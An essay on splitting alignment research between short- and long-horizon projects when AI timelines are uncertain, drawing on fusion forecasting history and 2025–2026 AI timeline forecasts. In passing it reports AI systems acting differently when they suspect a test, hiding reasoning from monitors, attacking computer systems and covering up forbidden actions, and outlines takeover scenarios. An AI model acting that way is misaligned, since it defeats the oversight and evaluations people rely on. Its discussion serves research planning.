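# Dividing alignment research between near and distant payoffs when the forecast deadline keeps moving

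## The problem of dividing research between near and distant payoffs

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that current work mostly concerns behaviour. Some alignment research produces usable results within months, while other work needs a decade. Nobody knows when AI will become so capable that further research comes too late to matter. The right split between the two kinds of research depends on that date, so anyone who funds or directs the work has to divide people and money between them without knowing it.

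Funders face this choice now. The UK government's AI Security Institute helps fund the Alignment Project, which began in 2025 and awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, with grants of up to £1 million. £27 million could instead fund six small teams for ten years at £450,000 a year each.

The word "alignment" covers several aims, and it helps to choose one before comparing payoffs. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three: AI that carries out its tasks reliably, AI that does not worsen social harms such as bias or misinformation, and AI that does not pursue its own goals to the point of taking control from people. Progress on one can set back another. For example, training a model to make fewer factual errors serves the first aim, but someone worried about takeover may object because it would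 also make a hostile system more competent. The third aim matters most for timing. People can usually correct a biased system after its release, but a takeover would end their chance to correct anything, so research to prevent one has a deadline.

### Short-horizon and long-horizon work

The payoff horizon of a project is the time from starting it to having a result that someone can use, including any delay after the researchers finish. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the horizon for a book at about five years, which covers the planning, the contract, the writing, the publisher's delays, and then a year or more before the book has much effect. Similarly, a safety tool that works in the laboratory has not reached its payoff until a company runs it.

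Short-horizon work is research that should be usable within about two years. For example, evaluators can test a current model for deception by setting it tasks in which lying or hiding something would help it, then checking what it does. They can have an answer within weeks about a model that people are already using. The answer also dates quickly, because the next model needs new tests, and probably better ones. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, it concluded that its results could not offer reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often remarked that it seemed to be in a test.

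Another short-horizon project is building monitors, which watch a model while it works and flag or stop bad behaviour. The simplest monitors read what the model writes, including its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that newer models solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, so these monitors may catch less. His team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

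Long-horizon work needs five years or more. One example is a theory of when an agent's original goals would survive as it learns, rewrites parts of itself or builds a successor. An agent is a system that acts to reach goals. Researchers have to work out the right concepts before they can design a decisive experiment, so the schedule is hard to predict or shorten. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, turned to theory of this general kind in 2013 under the name Agent Foundations, according to its own history (MIRI, 2024).

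Founding a research field is also long-horizon work, because the first people in it must train the next ones before it can achieve much. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to start. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek them out.

Many projects take between two and five years and belong to neither class. A project's horizon is also separate from the danger it addresses. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a paper on priorities in AI ethics, argues that the usual near-term and long-term labels conflate four different dimensions. Building a monitor to catch an AI system trying to escape human control is short-horizon work on an extreme danger, while a twenty-year study of how chatbots affect children would be long-horizon work on a danger that exists today.

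### The deadline and the milestones

The deadline is the date after which further human-directed alignment research can no longer change how advanced AI turns out. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a similar idea, the point of no return, which is the day people who want to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. He stresses that this day may come years before any AI system holds power and gives three ways it could happen.

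- A company has a superhuman system that it keeps contained and cannot align. Rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time left to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that nobody can win the political fight to slow them down, while safety methods fall further behind.
- AI built for persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously.

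Forecasters mostly predict milestones in what AI can do. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for that work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers with no AI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses full automation of AI research and development. Ord prefers a threshold based on AI's effects on the world, such as having doubled the rate of technological progress.

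The deadline is distinct from these milestones and can come before or after them. In Kokotajlo's second and third cases, it passes before AI has reached any of them, except perhaps the first. It could also come well after AI research is fully automated. Forethought's note points out that if progress is slow after that point, people may be able to direct AI researchers of about human ability for a long time, and human-directed alignment work would continue throughout. Lifland and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position, which puts the deadline close to the milestone. A planner who uses a milestone date as the deadline assumes the two coincide, usually without noticing.

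Treating the deadline as a single day is a simplification too. Kokotajlo allows that influence might decline over several years. It may also run out sooner for some kinds of work than for others. An engineer can improve a monitor in the last month, but researchers have to develop a new theory early enough for someone to build a system on it.

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, and it is best given as a probability for each year rather than a single date. Ord reproduces a timeline that Kokotajlo gave earlier in 2026 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Someone who heard only "2028" would plan badly for most of the outcomes Kokotajlo thought possible.

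In a receding forecast, the predicted date moves later as time passes without the event, as when an expert says "ten years away" in 2000 and again in 2010. Forecasts of advanced AI have moved in both directions, and the predicted dates moved sharply earlier in 2026, so a planner cannot count on them to keep moving later.

### Two opposite errors

Suppose a planner believes the deadline is about three years away and funds only work that will pay off by then. One proposal needs six years. At the first review, the planner rejects it because it would finish three years too late, and funds monitors and tests instead. A year later, the deadline is still forecast to be three years away, which is now year 4, but the project would not finish until year 7, so the planner rejects it again. If this repeats every year for twelve years, the project never starts, even though there was enough time to complete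 it twice.

This is the rolling-horizon trap, in which planners repeatedly plan over a period too short for long projects, so nobody starts or finishes them even though there turns out to be enough time. No single review contains an obvious mistake, since each refusal followed from the forecast and the short projects were probably useful. But the planner was refusing to start a project that, under the same rule, they would have supported once it was half done. If someone had started it at the outset, it would have needed only three more years by year 3, and the planner would have gladly funded the rest.

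Ord lists founding a field, foundational research and training students among the activities that bring large benefits but slowly, and he says that most of them look worse than quicker options if one counts only the next three years. He nearly did not write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought advanced AI might be too close. The book came out in time, and he now considers it among the best things he has done. It is a fair example, but so far examples of this kind can only favor slow work, because the deadline has apparently not arrived and nobody can yet describe a book that came out too late.

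Several research groups have moved toward shorter horizons in the last few years. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving safety problems directly (Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic's team dropped full understanding of neural networks as its main aim and now puts more effort into work it expects to matter immediately or within 6 to 18 months. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough. Later that year, MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team. One reader objected that if MIRI wanted a pause in AI development, the extra time would be for that sort of research.

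Short-horizon work can become more valuable even when the deadline doesn't change, so these moves aren't necessarily instances of the trap. Lindsey's reasons have a lot to do with the present. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why.

The opposite error is just as harmful. If a research director puts ten of twenty people on projects that need ten years, and the deadline comes in two, twenty person-years of work are wasted, apart from whatever someone else can salvage from the notes. The larger loss may be the tests and monitors that those ten people would have built in the only two years when building them could help. This director's decisions can look as sensible as the planner's did. Earlier warnings had proved wrong, the deep questions were still unsolved, and each uneventful year made long projects seem more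 reasonable.

Kokotajlo makes the same point about careers, arguing that plans that take long to pay off are a bad idea if timelines are short, because the benefits may arrive too late. Forethought says in its note that detailed plans built on existing techniques are most valuable if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, and that outreach to school and college students is much less valuable in that case than if automation takes until 2035. Lifland and colleagues now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, and if the deadline follows closely, a ten-year project that begins in December 2026 will have only about a year before the deadline.

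The compromise of doing the short work now and the long work later, if time remains, fails in the twelve-year example because the time for the long work never comes. Forethought's note warns that some work for long timelines loses value when people put it off. It is hard to say which error is more common in practice. Ord suspects that governments and the wider world prepare too little for an early arrival, while the people who already work on AI risk may be betting too heavily on one. He admits he is unsure, since it is hard to know everything those people are working on.

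Whatever happened later, underfunding long-horizon work was a mistake only if the odds and payoffs at the time justified that work. If the planner had good reason to put the chance of six more years at one in twenty, and the six-year project was only somewhat better than the short ones, then the first refusal was correct and the quiet years that followed were luck. But those odds would have been hard to justify for long. Giving one-in-twenty odds at the start and again in year 6 implies that the chance of twelve quiet years was one in four hundred. The planner should have asked well before the end whether the forecasts deserved that much trust.

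A planner therefore starts with the record of past forecasts, uses it to assign a probability to each possible deadline year, and then uses those probabilities to value projects by when they pay off. Next, the planner decides whether to start or wait, what order to do the work in, and what shares to give short and long projects. The last step is to keep those shares in place through later reviews, when the forecast will have moved again.

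## What fusion and other technologies show about forecasts

Nuclear fusion is the best-known example of a technology whose predicted arrival keeps receding. Physicists have been trying since the 1950s to build a power station that runs on fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. An old joke says that fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. A planner may remember the joke and discount a forecast that advanced AI is three years away, but that is reasonable only if the fusion forecasters were wrong for reasons that also apply to AI, and if fusion is typical of technologies in general.

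### Forty years of fusion forecasts

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, checked the joke against 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. They searched academic databases for phrases such as "years away" and turned each statement into a number of years, using the midpoint of any range. They sorted the statements by whether the writer meant a demonstration plant (the first to send fusion power to the grid) or a commercial plant, and fitted straight lines and curves to see how the predicted wait changed over time.

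Their main result is four distances, in years, taken from the curve for first power. Adding each distance to the year of the forecast gives the implied date of first power.

| Forecast made around | Years to first fusion power | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating, but the implied dates are less encouraging. Between 1992 and 2012 the expected date slipped by about 28 years, so fusion was further away in 2012 than in 1992. Since then the date has stayed at 2040. An accurate forecast would stay the same, but ten years of stability is not much evidence when the date is still far enough off to move again.

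In the straight-line fits, the distance changed more slowly, shrinking by 2.5 years per decade for first power and 4.3 for a commercial plant. (One sentence of the paper swaps the two slopes, but the regression table and the next sentence agree on these figures.) If the distance shrinks by 2.5 years in a decade, the expected date still moves 7.5 years later. Neither slope is statistically significant. If there were no real trend, chance would produce slopes at least this large about one time in five or six.

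The data are also weaker than the decimals suggest. About a dozen of the 45 entries just repeat the joke, which is unsurprising because "always years" was one of the search phrases. Takeda and colleagues count these as forecasts because, they argue, people quote a number they believe. One entry, counted as a forecast of 50 years, is a 2011 book whose author wanted to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. The figure of 19.3 for first power depends heavily on a 1989 guess of "10 or 20 years", because it is the only such statement from before 2000. Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not design a systematic search.

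Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, draw the opposite conclusion from a similar collection. For forecasts made between 1986 and 2025, they plot the predicted year against the year of the forecast. As fusion gets close, the forecasts should converge on the diagonal, where the two years are the same. They infer from the plot that a conventional magnetic fusion reactor will not be available in the foreseeable future. But they are promoting smaller devices, many of them driven by lasers, and would be surprised if no reactor outside the main international project were running by 2039.

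The disagreement comes partly from whether one fits a straight line or a curve. Extending Takeda and colleagues' straight line brings the distance to first power to zero in about 2105, while their curve reaches zero in about 2031. I would not trust either date, and we can't tell from 45 loosely collected remarks which is better.

Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist with sixty years in the field, tells a harsher version of the joke. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalls that the reactor was 10 years away when the research programs were 10 years old, and 30 years away when they were 30 years old. On this account, the predicted wait grows as fast as the time already spent. The curve for commercial power partly fits this pattern, since it peaks at 53 years in 2001, when fusion research was about fifty years old. The curve for first power does not, because it shows a wait of only 19 years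 in 1992, when the research was about forty years old.

### The plan that gave a date for each budget

These numbers don't include what the forecasters assumed about funding. The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) is unusual in making that assumption explicit. The agency's planners knew that others would decide the budget, so they worked out five programs with different levels of effort and estimated when each would lead to a demonstration reactor.

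| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in billions of 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Level-of-effort research | perhaps never | no total |
| Moderately expanding | 2005 | 16.2 |
| Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| Maximum effective effort | about 1990 | 20.1 |

In the first program, the government would fund research at a fixed level to build basic understanding. ERDA warned that at this pace a practical fusion power system "might never be built". The accelerated program would have cost less in total than the two slower programs with completion dates, mainly because it had fewer years of running costs.

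The plan also allowed for technical problems. The 1998 date assumed a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds hot gas with magnets. If the tokamak performed poorly, the aggressive program could switch to a different kind of magnetic trap and finish around 2004, or to one of several less developed ideas and finish around 2007.

Stephen Dean, who chaired the planning group, writes in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that Congress adopted the goal in 1980, in an act that called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort. The energy crisis was ending, a new president took office three months later, and the government never carried out the act. In 1990 an advisory panel proposed a demonstration plant by 2025, with the yearly budget almost doubling to $620 million by 1996. Instead, Congress cut the budget to $244 million in 1996 and $225 million in 1997, and after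 that the program had no target date.

The aggressive program called for $703 million in 1997, in 1978 dollars. The actual budget was $225 million, or roughly $100 million in 1978 dollars, about a seventh of the planned amount. *Starpower*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, puts the budget in 1976, the year of the plan, at $166.3 million. After inflation, the 1997 budget was only about half that. US spending had fallen below the level at which ERDA thought fusion might never arrive.

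ERDA predicted a fusion reactor in 1998 if the funding came through, but it did not. That forecast was therefore neither refuted nor confirmed, though someone who remembers only that the government once promised fusion by 1998 will count it as a failure. The only part of the plan that anyone has really tried is the lowest level of effort, and ERDA's forecast for that level has been right so far.

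Many fusion researchers accept this explanation. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan blames funding at a "sub-critical level", which rose with the price of oil in the 1970s and fell with it in the late 1980s. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion startup, says in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* that many colleagues left for other subjects when funding was low and did not return when it recovered. Both men would benefit from more fusion funding, but the budget figures are independent of their testimony.

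### Funded projects that also ran late

Skeptics reply that money was never the only problem. Dean himself says that hot gas turned out to be much harder to contain than scientists in the 1950s had hoped. In 1979, while budgets were still rising, the federal audit office, GAO, criticized officials for optimistic public statements and cautioned that disappointments were possible. According to a note from Harvard's Belfer Center, going from a successful experiment to a power station requires a reactor that produces several times more energy than it takes to break even, runs most of the time rather than in short bursts, and survives neutrons that weaken most structural materials.

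The best way to separate the two explanations is to look at projects that did get their money. The National Ignition Facility, a multi-billion-dollar laser laboratory in California, had military funding, which held up much better than the energy budget. In 2004 Dean reported that it was aiming to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. The laboratory did not announce until December 2022 that it had got more energy out of a pellet than the lasers put in, so a goal that was forecast to take about six years took eighteen.

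Seven members, including the European Union and the United States, are paying for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France. According to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), construction began in 2010 with the first plasma, or hot ionized gas, due in 2018. In 2016 the ITER council moved that date to 2025. The current plan is to start fusion experiments with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in 2035. These delays happened with most of the money in place, which supports the skeptics. Underfunding can explain why nobody built the reactors of the 1976 plan, but full funding seems unlikely to have produced one in 1998.

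Assembly, at least, is going better now. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor core almost six months early. Luo's Xinhua report, *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展* (2026), says the seventh went in on November 25 and 26, and that ITER expects to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027. But ITER is an experiment and will never generate electricity.

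Private companies promise power sooner. Helion Energy, an American startup, plans to supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). But in September 2026, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was hedging on that schedule. A week later, *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) reported that investors had put in more money despite the uncertainty. Many other companies have promised power in the 2030s, so within about ten years their results will test fusion forecasts much better than any survey of old remarks.

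### Technologies that came late and early

Other technologies have arrived both earlier and later than forecast. Self-driving cars came later. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public eight years later, in October 2020, and only around Phoenix. Elon Musk's forecast was further off. In April 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, but Tesla's first small service started in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car.

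The HIV vaccine is a worse miss, though people often misquote the forecast as a promise of a working vaccine by 1986. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial of a candidate began in 1987, about a year later than she had hoped. More than forty years after her forecast, there is still no licensed vaccine.

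Forecasts for solar power, by contrast, were too pessimistic. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections by professional energy modelers of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the actual fall was about 15% a year. At the average projected rate, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020. It actually cost about $20.

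The Human Genome Project also beat its schedule. It began in 1990, was due to finish in 2005, and finished in April 2003. The price of sequencing then fell much faster than people extrapolating from computing would have expected. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing one human genome at about $95 million in 2001. If that cost had halved every two years, roughly as the cost of computing did, a genome would still have cost around $700,000 in 2015. By the end of that year it actually cost less than $1,500.

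### What larger samples show

Anyone can pick four cases to suit an argument, so larger samples are more useful. In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared past forecasts of many technologies with what happened. They found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate how long a technology would take as to underestimate it. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, predicted dates better than expert judgment, but experts were better at predicting whether something would happen at all.

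In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they called very likely by the year 2000. In Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel of experts judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of the forecasts about computing and communications were right. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) found the same pattern in forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Those forecasts were fairly accurate overall, and more accurate for technology that gathers and processes information than for technology with physical effects.

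This is some reason to take forecasts about AI more seriously than forecasts about fusion, but I would not give it much weight, because it is easier to predict that computers will get faster than to say when a program will be able to do a scientist's job. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, is more doubtful about the whole literature. He concluded that we can learn little from studies of old forecasts about how well people can predict ten or more years ahead, because most of the forecasters were too vague to score, gave no probabilities, and may not have been trying very hard to be accurate.

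Even so, a flawed sample of forecasts is better than a list of famous failures, because people do not remember forecasts at random. Suppose that in 1996 experts predicted that a hundred technologies would arrive in 2006. Fifty came early, thirty came late, and twenty have still not come, so the experts were too pessimistic as often as they were too optimistic. But in 2026 only the last twenty can still be joked about as ten years away, and the experts were too optimistic about all of them. Someone who learned about forecasting from these jokes would think that experts always expect technologies too soon.

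Turchi gives a real example. Engineers used to joke that electric rocket engines, too, were always thirty years away. Hundreds of spacecraft now use them, so the joke has died out, and nobody cites electric rockets as evidence that such jokes can be wrong.

People also selectively remember forecasts that were too pessimistic. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. People like to quote this when arguing that progress will surprise everyone, but it is no better a guide to the typical forecast than the fusion joke.

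### How far fusion resembles AI

Researchers in both fusion and AI made confident predictions in the 1950s, before they knew what the obstacles were. In both fields, people can mistake an impressive result for the final goal. Takeda, who co-founded a fusion company, told Gizmodo that a power plant has to combine magnets, materials, fuel production, maintenance and much else, and that solving one of these does not solve the others. Similarly, a forecaster who sees an AI system do well on a coding or mathematics test might overlook remaining obstacles, such as choosing research questions or working reliably for months without supervision.

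Trial and error is much faster in AI than in fusion, however. Turchi thinks electric rockets succeeded partly because engineers could quickly build and test new versions, while the size and cost of fusion machines may rule that out. In ERDA's aggressive program, the experimental power reactor and the demonstration reactor were about seven years apart. AI developers train and release new models within months, so they and the people forecasting their progress find out about mistakes much sooner.

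Funding matters at least as much. A fusion program earns almost nothing from electricity until the last step works, so it depends on governments or investors who are willing to wait, while AI companies sell each model along the way. US fusion budgets shrank, which is the main reason ERDA's dates failed, but AI companies' budgets have grown. If investors lost patience, though, AI forecasts could start to recede as fusion forecasts did, because most short AI timelines assume that companies will keep spending heavily on computing power. Planners should therefore record what each forecast assumes about funding, so they can tell later whether the forecaster misjudged the technology or the budget.

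Fusion is also a long-horizon research project, so it may be a better guide to alignment research than to AI. If researchers say that a new theory of alignment needs six years, a funder should ask how many people that assumes. Judging by the 1976 plan, a third of the staff might never finish the work, rather than finishing it in eighteen years. Even if the researchers get all the staff they asked for, the laser laboratory's record is a reason to check whether the project would still be worth funding if it took two or three times as long as planned.

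## How forecasts of advanced AI have moved

People joke that human-level AI, like fusion power, is always a fixed distance away, in this case 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using a database commissioned by MIRI that held 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI that could match human thinking. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or, where the predictor gave odds, the year with a 50% chance.

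Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had looked about as far ahead as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. They also tested and rejected the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

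The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as a possible entry. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read that entry as marking the experts, so Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error and blamed a miscommunication. MIRI added a warning to the paper in 2017.

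Some of the clustering remained after Armstrong regrouped the data, with 36% of all predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, and 27% among other AI researchers.

The cleaned version of AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 predictions and excludes duplicates, survey results and some entries that were not about general AI. Predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far in the future, as one would expect if the forecast were receding. But most were made within twenty years of one another, which is too short a period to show much. The median predicted year is 2030 in both versions of the dataset, so about half of these predictions have not come due. The clearest failures are six predictions from before 1980, all of which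 placed AI less than 30 years away.

### From fifty years to five

Since 2020, the forecast time until advanced AI has shrunk by much more than the number of years that have passed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that over four years, the average forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, fell from about 50 years away to about five. The expected date therefore moved from around 2070 to around 2030.

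Some of that movement has since reversed. In the year to February 2026, the date by which Metaculus forecasts a 50% chance of AGI moved two years later, to 2033. The question also defines AGI awkwardly. It requires robotic skills, which could delay the date. But it does not require an AI to work independently for long periods or produce new scientific ideas, so a system could qualify and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

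Published AI researchers shortened their forecasts too. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, their median date for AI that does every task better or more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. In 2022 they had expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

Other groups still give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting world events, said 2047.

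The same panel underestimated near-term progress on software tasks. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The panel expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete tasks of three to four hours with 80% success. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at three hours and six minutes. This does not refute a forecast of 2050, because writing software is only part of what the panel meant by AGI, but it is a reason to ask what would have to slow down for 2050 to be right.

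### One team's changing dates

Changes in forecasts are easier to follow within a single team that publishes its definitions and revisions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. That was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a member of the team, though many readers took the title as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and other members had later medians.

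The table gives the median dates of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, except in the last row, where the team said only that arrival in 2027 was likely. Only rows with the same milestone are comparable. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it should come after the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
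|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Early 2026 update | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

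During 2025 these forecast dates moved back by more than the time that passed. In nine months, Kokotajlo's date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved nearly three years later and Lifland's about four, partly because the team had corrected its own model. The mood among other observers was similar. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, Karpathy said he had never felt so far behind. Wiblin was finishing the research for a video on why timelines were getting longer when the mood reversed.

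The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts early in 2026, when new models continued the fast trend in METR's measurements. Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, rather than every 5.5. He also revised his judgment of what an Automated Coder would need to do. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% success, but one new model impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year.

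In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue, and were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed about how late the Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

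Less than three months later, on November 10, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, able to replace the best human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team also gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

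### What METR found at Anthropic

The main reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

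Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

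In July, Wiblin had seen the same index jump suddenly with Anthropic's Mythos model, then return to its old rate for two months. He suspected that Mythos was simply much bigger than earlier models and that progress had not permanently accelerated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models still fit this explanation but argues that the unreleased internal ones rule it out.

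METR's estimate is imprecise. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

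Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) In August, their most aggressive model had put the chance of this by November at less than 4%. They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments, gave July or September 2027.
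- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027.
- Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched a 1.7-fold speedup gave a median of February 2027.

These dates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods rely heavily on data from the same company over the same few months. If Anthropic's recent pace was unusual, or METR measured it badly, several of the dates will be wrong for the same reason. The team published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent. It warned that the modeling might contain errors, but doubted they would change the main conclusion.

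### Whether people have updated too far

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI may automate this research, but they expect a delay before it masters other work, where good training data are harder to collect. METR's study gives them no reason to revise that expectation.

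He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but Anthropic also uses compute for experiments, and a company has good reason to give more of it to researchers who have become more productive. In one model that Tadepalli uses, experimental compute growing at twice its usual rate would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even without extra help from AI.

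In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models, and he doubts the researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers that AI speeds up their labor by about 1.3 times, and overall progress by only 1.10 to 1.12 times.

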